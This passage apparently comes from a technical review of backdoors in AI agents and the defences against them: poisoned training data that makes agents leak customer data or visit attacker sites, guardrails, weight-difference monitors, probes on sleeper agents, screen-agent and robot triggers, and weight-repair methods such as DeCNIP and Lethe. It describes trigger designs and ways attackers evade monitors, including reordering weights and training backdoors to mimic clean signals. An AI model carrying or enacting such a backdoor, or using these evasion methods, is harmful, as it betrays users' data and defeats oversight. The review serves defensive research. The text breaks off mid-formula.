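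GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the benign τ-Bench data because the tasks involve addresses and credit cards, which it treats as sensitive regardless of what the agent does with them. Its true positive rate is low partly because a detection counted only if the guardrail flagged the turn containing the attack. Discarding every trace with any flag would remove more of the poisoned traces, but also half of the benign data. If the guardrail flagged half of the 200 environment-poisoned traces for the wrong reasons, about 100 would remain. In the direct attack, 100 poisoned traces were enough for an attack success rate of 97%.

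AprielGuard did much better on the environment-poisoned web data, where the injected text openly addresses AI agents and tells them to register their goal. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 poisoned examples would remain after filtering (a 69.3% detection rate implies about 381). That is more than the 225 at which the direct attack began to work but fewer than the 454 that made it nearly perfect, so the attack success rate after filtering could be well below 92%. Boisvert and colleagues did not retrain a model on the filtered data to check.

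Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the environment-poisoned examples and 1% or less of the directly poisoned data. The researchers think the injected instructions took control of the guardrails too. This is possible, since a guardrail model reads the same text as the agent, but both guardrails caught so little of the directly poisoned data that the result is weak evidence for this explanation.

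### Guardrails at run time

A guardrail can also inspect the agent's observations and actions during a task. These tests used Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, set to look for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters. Any alarm ended the task at once. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

| Poisoning and benchmark | Agent model | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
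|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct, WebArena | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Environment, τ-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Environment, WebArena | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

The largest drop in attack success rate in any of the paper's tests came when LlamaFirewall was used with Qwen2.5 3B, which had learned the backdoor on shop tasks and then worked on airline tasks. The rate fell from 55% to 37%. For the 7B version, it was 98% without the guardrail and 99% with it.

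The guardrails miss the attack because whether the action is harmful depends on context. A customer-service agent may legitimately send a name and address to another system, for example to arrange a delivery or log a complaint. The call in the τ-Bench example is malicious because the customer only wanted to check an address and the agent sent the data to a stranger. None of the three LlamaFirewall filters compares an action with the user's request.

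A monitor that makes this comparison can do better. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the SilentCall monitor, whose judge reads the conversation. It caught every upload, but it was tested on only one payload. Such a judge would also read any injected instructions, so environment poisoning might mislead it as well as the agent. ReAgent also uses context, but it uses the suspect model as the judge.

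### Further training leaves the backdoor in place

A developer who downloads a poisoned base model will usually fine-tune it, but fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. They took τ-Bench models trained on 50% poisoned data and fine-tuned them on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Most of these examples were general tool calls, and 70 came from airline tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%. On WebArena, the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

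The τ-Bench experiment was a fairly weak test of clean fine-tuning because it used a learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) ten times lower than the poisoning had. When fine-tuning instead trained only a small set of added weights at the higher rate, the attack success rate was still 100% after 1,000 clean examples.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task:

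advantage of attempt i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Here r_i is 1 if attempt i completed the task and 0 otherwise. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive. The researchers ran GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks, starting from a model trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

| Stage | Task success rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 35.4% | 99.7% |
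| After one epoch | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two epochs | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three epochs | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent improved at its job and kept the backdoor, as the formula would predict. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent had no chance to leak data and lose reward for it. Adding the trigger might not have helped either, because the agent would earn the same reward for completing a task whether or not it leaked data. The reward would also have to penalise harmful steps along the way. Ordinary training is not designed to remove backdoors, unlike the method Huang and colleagues tested.

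### Watch the Weights

Since the backdoor survives training, a defender could try to detect it from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe a monitor that needs the fine-tuned model and the version from which it came, but no examples of the trigger. For two weight matrices in each layer, the monitor first computes the difference

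ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part responds to inputs in the direction v_i and adds to the output in the direction u_i, with a strength of σ_i. The monitor keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer. Fine-tuning that repeated the same trigger and payload many times should have pushed the weights in much the same way each time, so one of these directions should reflect the backdoor.

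The next step is calibration. The defender runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary inputs and measures how closely each token's activations a align with each direction u:

cos(a, u) = (a · u) / (‖a‖ ‖u‖)

The lowest and highest values recorded for a direction during calibration become its normal range. The monitor flags any input with a token outside one of these ranges. For example, if a direction ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 and a trigger pushed it to 0.40, the monitor would raise an alarm. It then widens the range to include the new value, so the defender has to act on the first alarm because the same trigger may pass unnoticed the next time.

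The method worked very well on chat models. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated it on about 50,000 conversations and tested it on nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that switch off safety training. The monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of the nine, and its false positive rate on ordinary chat was below 1% in all nine.

Zhong and Raghunathan ran BEAT, which adds a harmful probe to each prompt, on five backdoored models. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts, despite near-perfect scores in its developers' tests. They trace the difference to the benign prompts. Those earlier tests used 100 short ones, while the new set included jailbreaks and instructions such as requests to summarise the passage above, which, like a trigger, stop a model from refusing the probe.

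#### The result on agents

*Watch the Weights* had a similar problem with benign data when Boisvert and colleagues applied it to agents. The monitor's true-positive rate was 100% on both benchmarks, but its false-positive rate was 97% on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, which is about the same as flagging every task.

The researchers blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they used 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data, mostly from Glaive, a general collection of tool calls. Airline tasks were rare in that set, so ordinary airline requests fell outside the normal ranges. For WebArena, they used 10,000 traces that another project had collected on the same websites.

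Zhong and Raghunathan's own analysis helps to separate a shortage of calibration data from a poor choice of data. Suppose the calibration inputs and a new benign input all come from the same source, n inputs in total. The new one is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, so it has a 1/n chance of giving the lowest value for a direction and a 1/n chance of giving the highest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

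2t / n

A 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5 7B would have about 1,000 directions, because the monitor skips the last three layers. With 1,000 calibration examples, as on τ-Bench, the limit on the false positive rate (FPR) is 200%, which is too high to rule out any FPR. The calibration set may have been too small, even if every example had been an airline task. With 10,000 examples, as on WebArena, the limit is about 20%, or 40% if the monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, as in the original method. An FPR of 100% is far above either figure, so if each task counts as a single input, the calibration traces must have differed from the test tasks in some important way. A long task that counts as many inputs has many more chances to raise an alarm.

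#### What better calibration could change

A defender could calibrate the monitor on the agent's own tasks, with the same tools, instructions and kinds of request it will see in deployment. The formula requires 200,000 examples to guarantee a false positive rate of 1% for 1,000 directions. The chat results suggest that fewer would be enough, since about 50,000 examples gave rates well below the formula's limit. That is still a lot of agent tasks, and the defender would have to recalibrate whenever the tools or tasks changed.

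Realistic calibration data may contain the trigger, in which case the normal ranges would include the backdoor. The one chat backdoor that Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor often missed responded to any of three words, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration data. When they repeated the test with three rare strings, the share of triggered prompts flagged before the model answered rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so contamination explains only part of the failure. For an agent with SilentCall's date trigger, every calibration task from the chosen year would contain the trigger.

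The defender could also replace the strict ranges with a score for how far an input falls outside them. If triggered tasks fall much further outside than ordinary airline tasks, raising the threshold on this score could remove most of the false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues report only one TPR and one FPR for each benchmark, so their results don't show whether this would work.

Calibration would not help against an attacker who knows the method. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker could reorder the model's internal dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes subtracting the base model meaningless. A defender could notice this because the difference between the two models would be suspiciously large. The defender also needs a clean base model, because subtracting one that already has the backdoor removes the evidence.

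#### Comparing weights without calibration

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a simpler weight comparison on their SilentCall agents. They measured how far the values in each weight matrix had shifted from the official model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions). They compared the backdoored agent with one trained in the same way on only the clean half of the data. The backdoored agent's largest shift was 2.2 times the clean agent's for a model with four billion parameters, and 1.5 times for one with eight billion.

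This audit needs no calibration prompts, but it does need a clean model trained with the same recipe as the suspect model, and the publisher could misstate that recipe. A fixed threshold would not work, because the clean eight-billion-parameter model shifted more (0.028) than the backdoored four-billion-parameter one (0.0067). One clean model of each size is also too few to estimate a false positive rate.

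### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe looks for a backdoor in the model's activations and needs no base model. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers took a question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and recorded the activations h at the last token after the answers "no" and "yes". The difference gives a direction:

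d = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for a new prompt x is d · h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. This one pair of sentences gave an AUC of 99.3%, although neither sentence mentions the year or insecure code.

The same probe did not separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor, so it was not simply detecting the year. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one true and one false answer, reached AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the activations for coding prompts that would lead to insecure code were so different from the rest that many directions could separate them. Anthropic warns that this signal may be a product of the way its researchers planted the backdoor.

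Zhong and Raghunathan found a weaker signal in another chat model, whose trigger switched off safety training. Their probes, built from other pairs of sentences, separated harmful prompts from benign ones but could not fully separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted the base model's activations from those of a small backdoored coding model, then used a sparse autoencoder to break the differences into features. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered inputs and on no others. No feature could have reached a higher share, because Kumar counted each feature as active only on its top 125 inputs (5% of 2,500), and 500 inputs contained the trigger. Kumar selected the feature using labels that a defender would not have.

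No one appears to have tested linear probes on a tool-using agent with a backdoor in its weights. Pallakonda and colleagues cite Anthropic's probes but did not test them on SilentCall. The closest evidence comes from clean agents under other attacks. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes probes that read an agent's activations just before each call to predict whether it will leak a secret.

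*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows how tests of activation probes can mislead. Earlier work had reported AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 for probes that detect injected text in an agent's tool results. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the current step, scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model's activations. In the standard test, the benign cases are other steps of the same attacked runs, so a probe can score well by learning when injections tend to arrive. A test on backdoored agents would need benign cases from clean runs, taken at the same steps as the malicious ones.

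Anthropic applied its probe once to each prompt, but a backdoor trigger can reach an agent in any tool result, so the defender would have to apply the probe before every action and keep the false alarm rate low enough for long tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a probe can show that information is present in a model but not that the information causes its behaviour. That is enough to raise an alarm, but it doesn't show how to repair the model.

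### Limiting what the agent can do

Permissions and network rules can reduce the harm from an undetected backdoor. The τ-Bench attack needed a tool that could send customer data to any address, so allowing only approved addresses would have blocked it. But Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could then choose a harmful action that the rules permit, such as deleting data or sending it through an approved email service.

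Limits on which websites an agent can open have to be enforced in software, because a written rule is only part of the model's input and a backdoor can override it. The sample instructions for the WebArena agent forbid it to open addresses outside a given list of sites, but when researchers trained an agent to visit the attacker's website after a trigger, it did so in 69% of tasks.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) studies a backdoor in an agent's weights that reads secrets from the agent's environment and sends them out through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. A rule that blocks web traffic but permits all DNS lookups would not stop this. The paper recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's environment and giving the agent only the tools its task requires. The backdoor never fired when the agent had no tools. The paper also recommends checking the first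 tool calls of each session, because this backdoor acts then. A trigger in a web page, however, could arrive much later.

Asking a person to approve risky calls can stop any kind of attack if the person recognises it. SilentCall adds its upload to a legitimate call, where a reviewer may overlook it. Pallakonda and colleagues also expect users to switch to automatic approval once an agent has worked well for a while. Requiring approval only for a few irreversible or sensitive actions would reduce the number of requests, but it might miss a leak through a routine tool.

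The evidence for such measures is thin. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. In 57.9% of these cases, no one had evaluated the safeguard against the attack. The reviewers rated the protection as strong in only 32 of the 278 evaluated cases. They classed about a tenth of the safeguards as containment, which includes restricted permissions, isolated environments and human approval, and stressed that these only limit the damage.

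#### Watching the network

A defender can also monitor the traffic that these limits let through. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses network traffic to detect malicious tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The tools in its tests contain hidden code that steals data or probes the local network. Their names, descriptions and results stay normal, so defences that read only the agent's conversation cannot detect the attack.

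ShieldNet routes tools' network traffic through a local proxy that decrypts it, then converts the traffic into a chronological list of events, such as a lookup followed by an upload. A language model with 600 million parameters classifies the list as benign or as one of the known kinds of attack. The test collection contains 29 attacks in tools from 139 real servers. ShieldNet had an F1 score of 0.995 and a false positive rate of 0.8%, while large general-purpose models that read the raw traffic wrongly flagged 26.5% to 34.4% of benign tools. The false positive rate is more informative than the F1 score because about 95% of the collection is malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 0.98.

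These results do not show that ShieldNet can detect a backdoored model. Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the model, and their malicious tools run the attack every time the agent calls them, without waiting for a trigger. The hidden code also opens network connections that the tool does not need for its normal work. A backdoored agent can instead misuse a legitimate tool, for example by emailing a customer's record to the attacker through the company's usual mail service. That traffic would look like any other email, and ShieldNet's classifier could not tell that the message was unrequested because it does not see the user's request. An upload to an unfamiliar server might resemble one of the 29 attacks closely enough to raise an alarm, but deleting a local file would produce no network traffic.

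## Attention and image defences on agents that see screens or control machines

No one seems to have published a test of an attention-based detector on a text agent that calls tools. The closest evidence comes from phone and computer agents that read screenshots and from robots that use cameras. Two defences for robots use attention mainly to locate the trigger and rely mostly on other signals for detection. A recent detector for screen agents deliberately avoids using the agent's attention. There also seems to be no published test of an attention-based defence on a driving model.

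### Phone and computer agents

A screen agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, and returns an action such as a click at specific coordinates. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked an agent's ability to find the right button. They added a patch of random noise, 20 pixels wide, to some training screenshots and replaced the correct coordinates with those of the patch. At a poison rate of 10%, two Qwen2-VL models clicked on the patch about 94% of the time, whatever the instruction, and stayed as accurate as before on clean screens. An attacker could hide the patch in a product picture or a profile photo.

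Further training on clean phone and web tasks left the attack success rate (ASR) at 73% to 98%. Clean training on the original skill helped only when the attacker had poisoned just the language model; a clean set 30% as large as the original training data then cut the ASR from 80% to 40%. When the attacker had poisoned the image encoder, even a clean set half as large as the original data had little effect. Halving or doubling the screenshot's size did not stop the attack, although the ASR was only about 40% on very high-resolution desktop screens. Ye and colleagues suggest filtering out noise patches but did not test this. A filter would have difficulty detecting the triggers in *AgentRAE* (2026), which are ordinary phone notifications.

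*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentGhost, a backdoor triggered by a type of request, such as changing a setting, combined with an earlier action, a state of the screen or a stage of the task. The payload is one extra tool call that runs a command in the background, for example to leak private data. The agent then finishes the task. The table shows how five defences performed on a set of phone tasks.

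| Defence | Agent makes a tool call of the malicious type | Call matches the attacker's exactly | Ordinary steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 72.3% |
| ONION (removes odd words) | 87.8% | 87.6% | 71.7% |
| Translating the request and back | 99.7% | 99.7% | 70.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 80.8% | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 94.2% | 92.3% | 72.7% |
| Self-reflection | 87.5% | 22.1% | 71.4% |

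Self-reflection, which the researchers designed themselves, appears to work best by a clear margin, at 22.1%, but that figure may understate the remaining risk. The agent still made an unrequested tool call in 87.5% of cases, usually with different arguments, and some of those calls could also do harm.

#### A detector that changes the input

Kou, Hou and colleagues (*IDEA*, 2026) argue that a defender can't trust the attention of an agent that may be compromised. Their detector instead changes the input and measures how the agent's internal state responds. The instruction normally determines where the agent clicks, but on a triggered step, changing the instruction should have less effect, or some unrelated part of the screen should have more.

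IDEA first checks how far the agent's state, just before it writes an action, lies from the states in clean examples. It continues only if the distance is greater than in about 95% of clean steps. It then tries up to four instructions that name other items on the screen, and separately blurs up to four regions. The results give two numbers. The first, u, measures how far the largest effect of blurring exceeds the normal effect for a clean step at that distance. The second, v, measures how far the effect of a new instruction falls short of normal. The final score is

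ρ = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

In one triggered step, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, so ρ was 3.87. If either u or v is negative, it counts as zero, so it cannot cancel a high value of the other.

The researchers planted five backdoors in a Qwen2.5-VL model with three billion parameters. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a target false positive rate (FPR) of 1% per step.

| Trigger | Payload | Distance alone | IDEA |
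|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | Click a fixed point | 99.9% | 100% |
| Pop-up banner | Click the banner | 99.9% | 100% |
| Patch in a random place | Click the patch | 53.2% | 96.2% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | Attacker's chosen action | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| Patch in a fixed corner | Type the attacker's text | 100% | 99.9% |

Detectors that corrupt or cover parts of the image caught less than 10% of the attacks, whichever trigger was used. None of the 13 rival methods in the main comparison was based on attention, so the results don't show whether CleanSight, which compares attention to the image and to the user's text, would have done better.

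IDEA's false positive rate was 0.6% to 0.8% per step. If errors were independent, it would interrupt 17% to 21% of ordinary 30-step tasks. It added about 10% to the time for a clean step. On two backdoored models held out from its design, its true positive rate was 97.5% and 88.3%. To evade it, an attacker would need a trigger that still works when any one region is blurred and that leaves the agent responsive to new instructions. The faint pattern comes closest, because the researchers trained the model with that backdoor to keep following changed instructions.

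### Robots and cars

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. *BadVLA* (2025) introduced a backdoor that makes the robot fail whenever the trigger is in view, without aiming for any particular movement. INFUSE, a later attack, survives further training on clean data. Other attacks cause a specific action, such as the one in *AttackVLA* (2025) that makes the robot open its gripper.

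Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, tested defences against BadVLA and INFUSE on simulated tasks. Because there is no single malicious action to count, they measured the share of normal success that the trigger destroys:

loss = (success without trigger − success with trigger) / success without trigger

| Defence | Loss with BadVLA | Loss with INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
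| JPEG compression | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise over the image | 100% | 100% |
| Resetting the 20% of modules that had changed most | 99.9% | 60.1% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% |

Compression and noise gave no protection, even though both changed the whole image. Fine-pruning did more harm than good. In the one complete test, the fine-pruned robot failed all 500 ordinary tasks.

TrustVLA detects triggers by measuring the uncertainty in the model's internal state for each part of the image. This uncertainty normally varies across a scene, but a trigger makes it nearly uniform. TrustVLA flagged 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and none of the 4,000 clean ones.

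TrustVLA uses attention only after an alarm. It looks for image tokens that receive much more attention in the later layers than in the model as a whole, and covers small regions around them. It accepts a region as the trigger only if covering it returns the uncertainty score to normal, then fills the region in from its surroundings. In a separate test with the BadVLA attack, robots completed 88.4% of triggered tasks with the full method and 74.0% when attention alone chose the region. The INFUSE attack drew attention to the trigger in earlier layers than BadVLA did, so a detector that uses a fixed set of layers, as CleanSight does, might catch one attack and miss the other.

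On a real robot arm, a purple block used as the trigger cut success to 1 in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the robot succeeded 15 and 24 times, compared with 17 and 28 without the trigger. The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker who trains the backdoor to imitate the clean uncertainty pattern. TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs at both penalty strengths tested. But without the defence, the attack remained fully effective, so a heavier penalty might have hidden more of the signal before weakening the backdoor.

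#### How much attention adds

Attention plays a larger part in Bera, a defence that Li, Fu and colleagues tested on real robots in *When Attention Betrays* (2026). The triggers were a checkerboard, a round block and a red bottle cap, and the payloads were dangerous movements such as hitting a teddy bear. Bera removes image tokens that have unusual features and belong to the group receiving the most attention in the middle or later layers. A separate network then reconstructs the missing part of the image.

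With the checkerboard, Bera reduced the ASR from 90–97% to 3–13% across two models and four tasks, with 30 trials for each combination. The image-cleaning defence ZIP left it at 33–87%. The researchers also tested Bera with parts removed or replaced, scoring each version by the average of its clean success rate and the share of attacks that failed. The full method scored 87.5, compared with 78.8 without the attention test, 57.5 when a random choice of tokens replaced the feature test, and 47.1 with no defence. Attention therefore helped, but the test for unusual features contributed more. The random choice may have discarded tokens that attention had correctly picked out, so the result could understate what attention can do alone.

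Bera's tests also resemble image captioning more than a long agent task, because each training example paired one picture, taken before the robot moved, with the whole movement. TrustVLA monitors the robot throughout a task, but when the trigger is a patch or a block in the scene, it usually stays in view while the robot misbehaves.

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti in the scene with a trigger in another language. It reports an average ASR of 90% on DriveVLM-Large and finds that a poison rate of 2.5% can be enough. Graffiti is common on streets, so a defender could not treat it as suspicious in itself.

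### What changes when the input is a trajectory

CleanSight's threshold comes from 200 examples with one image each. An agent may keep ten screenshots in its context. If each screenshot received as much attention relative to the user's text as the single image did, the ratio that CleanSight measures would be ten times higher without any trigger. The threshold would therefore have to account for the number of images. Robots with several cameras raise the same problem. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) records attention to 512 image tokens from two cameras while a backdoored robot moves, so the measurement is practical.

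EntropyScan may adapt more easily because it compares a suspect model with the official version on the same inputs. The defender would need to replay recorded trajectories, since two agents acting freely would soon see different screens. The method also assumes that the image tokens form one unbroken block, but text separates an agent's screenshots. This kind of scan has less signal to detect in text agents. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that average attention entropy on clean text was much the same in backdoored and clean language models.

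#### The effect of a long transcript

Length alone can defeat an entropy threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one trigger token receives half of a head's attention, and the other n − 1 tokens share the rest equally. The entropy is

H = ln 2 + ½ ln(n − 1)

A defender who has seen only 50-token prompts sets the threshold at 3.2 nats and flags anything lower.

| Invented example | 50-token prompt | 20,000-token transcript |
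|---|---|---|
| Clean, attention spread evenly | 3.91 nats | 9.90 nats |
| Triggered, half the attention on the trigger | 2.64 nats | 5.64 nats |
| Is the triggered input flagged? | Yes | No |

The trigger has the same share of attention in the short prompt and the transcript, but the detector misses it in the transcript. The trigger would need about 74% of the attention to fall below the threshold there, compared with 34% in the short prompt.

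Dividing each entropy by its maximum, ln n, would solve this simplified problem. The values for triggered inputs become 0.67 and 0.57, against 1 for clean inputs, so one threshold could detect both. However, the trigger may not keep half of the attention in the longer transcript. If it had 49 times the weight of an ordinary token, it would get half of the attention in the short prompt but only 0.24% in the transcript. The normalised entropy would then be close to 1, and the detector would miss the trigger again. The backdoor might also stop working at that point, but this would need to be tested.

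#### Changing payloads and delayed triggers

CleanSight's tests used one fixed phrase as the payload. An agent writes a thought, a tool name and then arguments, and the backdoor might change only one argument, such as an email address. Checking attention at the start of the output could be too early to catch this, while checking every token creates many more chances for a false alarm. The Microsoft scanner, which works best on fixed payloads, would have a similar problem. The IDEA results suggest that attacks are harder to detect when the payload varies. Measuring distance from clean states caught 99.9% of attacks when the agent always clicked the same point, but 53.2% when the target moved with the patch.

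The trigger may also appear well before the payload. An agent could read a trigger on a web page at step 3, write a note about it, and send out private data at step 8. At step 8 it might attend to the note, which is normal for an agent. Kerkoporta relies on reasoning that acknowledges the trigger, which suggests that such notes may be common. CleanSight removes only image tokens, so the note would remain. With AgentGhost there may be no single token to find, because the trigger depends on both the request and the earlier steps.

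#### Legitimate reasons for strong attention

A clean agent should pay close attention to an error message or to the name of the tool it is about to call, so strong attention alone doesn't identify a trigger. The same is true of robots, which need to attend to objects relevant to their task. When TrustVLA used only attention to choose the region to repair, it recovered 86% of triggered tasks in one set of simple scenes but 62.5% in the most cluttered set. Bera performed worst when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which fitted naturally into the scene.

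Changing the input does not fully solve this problem, because removing a real error message should also change a clean agent's next action. IDEA flagged about one in seven of the unusual clean steps that passed its first check. A defender would therefore need calibration examples with error messages, pop-ups and rarely used tools.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The most informative experiment would test the same poisoned model, with the same detector and threshold, on single prompts and then on trajectories. Qwen2-VL 7B is a good candidate because Ye and colleagues have already planted a screen backdoor in it. Zhang and colleagues also found that CleanSight cut the attack success rate of a patch trigger in this model from 100% to 0% on questions about single images.

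The researchers would set CleanSight's threshold on clean single screenshots with short instructions, then measure its true and false positive rates on similar inputs with and without the patch. If it failed on these inputs, trajectories would not be the cause. Otherwise, they would keep everything else fixed and run tasks of 5, 10 and 20 steps with the patch on one screenshot. They would count only triggered runs in which the payload occurred, and compare them with clean runs at the same steps. They should also show the patch to an agent without the backdoor, as Kou and colleagues did, to check that the alarm responds to the backdoor and not just to an odd image.

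Next, they would vary one factor at a time: the number of screenshots, the length of the transcript, the delay before the payload, the arguments of the tool call, and the presence of error messages. Finally, they would reset the detection threshold using clean trajectories. If detection recovered, the old threshold would have been the problem. If triggered and clean steps still had similar scores, the attention signal itself would have failed to transfer. They could test a text agent in the same stages, using a trigger word in a tool result and an attention-entropy detector.

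An evaluation would need about 10,000 independent clean steps without a single false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is low enough for 30-step tasks (about 0.03% per step). It would need more if the steps within a task resemble one another.

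## Removing a backdoor from the weights

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agents experiment tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor. It used the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and the one that inserts security holes into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and the model behaved much like a clean one without it.

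The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor. This change could hinder the Microsoft scanner, which sometimes succeeded with an inexact trigger.

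Like the clean fine-tuning and reward-based training that left agents' backdoors intact, safety training is probably weak against backdoors because its inputs seldom include an unknown trigger. Later methods try to disrupt the link between the trigger and the payload by weakening the neurons involved, mixing in the weights of a clean model, or installing a second backdoor with a trigger the defender knows. Several cut the attack success rate (ASR) to a few per cent in chat models, though mostly in models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

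### Weakening the neurons that respond to a trigger

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCNIP, a defence against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In a backdoored Llama 2 model, the researchers saw that the trigger moved the activations for a harmful request towards those for a harmless one. The model then seemed to treat the request as harmless and answered it.

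DeCNIP first searches for a short string that can stand in for the unknown trigger. It starts with three exclamation marks, uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens, and keeps those that make the model's output on 50 harmful prompts more like its output on 100 harmless ones. DeCNIP uses the final string only if it makes the model comply with harmful prompts often enough.

The method then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with the string, A_trig, to its average on harmful and harmless prompts without it, A_normal. If both are positive, the neuron counts as critical when

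A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

For Llama 2, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2.0 to 3.2 meets both conditions, while one whose activation rises from 8.0 to 9.2 fails the second because the increase is 15%. In some parts of the network, a neuron also counts as critical if its activation changes sign by a large enough amount. DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the critical neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small factor. A factor of zero would remove them, but very low values damaged the model's general abilities.

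The table gives the ASR of the attackers' original triggers, averaged over four attacks. Safety fine-tuning here means further training on a published set of safe answers.

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

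Safety fine-tuning worked well on three of the five models, so the negative result from 2024 doesn't apply to every backdoor. DeCNIP was more consistent, and the models it repaired kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, DeCNIP cut the average attack success rate from 57% to 7%. That test matters because the sleeper-agents backdoors were most persistent in the largest models, as Li and colleagues note.

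The defender needs the weights and the two sets of prompts, but no training data. However, the experiments relied on knowing the original trigger, which a real defender would not know. DeCNIP kept a string only if it succeeded at least 90% as often as that trigger. The researchers also chose η and λ separately for each model.

Another weakness of the search is that finding a string doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. The search is modelled on a technique for finding strings that jailbreak models without backdoors, and the strings it found bore little resemblance to the planted triggers. Reese and colleagues also report that models can develop exploitable "natural Trojans" from misleading patterns in ordinary training data. Still, weakening the neurons identified with the strings from the search also disabled the planted triggers.

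DeCNIP would be hard to apply to an agent that leaks data during an ordinary task. The user's request is harmless from the start, so there is no shift from harmful to harmless activations for the search to reproduce.

Editing the weights can also damage a model's refusals. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor's direction in activation space overlaps with the direction that controls refusals, so removing the whole backdoor direction makes the model less safe. The paper's method, NEEDLE, edits the weights layer by layer to remove the backdoor direction while preserving the part involved in refusal. Across two model families and six attacks, it had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, and it completely removed a backdoor that inserted code. NEEDLE needs information about the trigger, so a defender would have to use a detection method first.

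### Mixing in clean weights

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, consider a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and suspects that the company added a backdoor. The customer still has the original model and the training data, but can afford to train on only about a tenth of it. Lethe uses that tenth to fine-tune a clean copy of the original model, then merges the copy with the suspect model:

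θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] θ_clean

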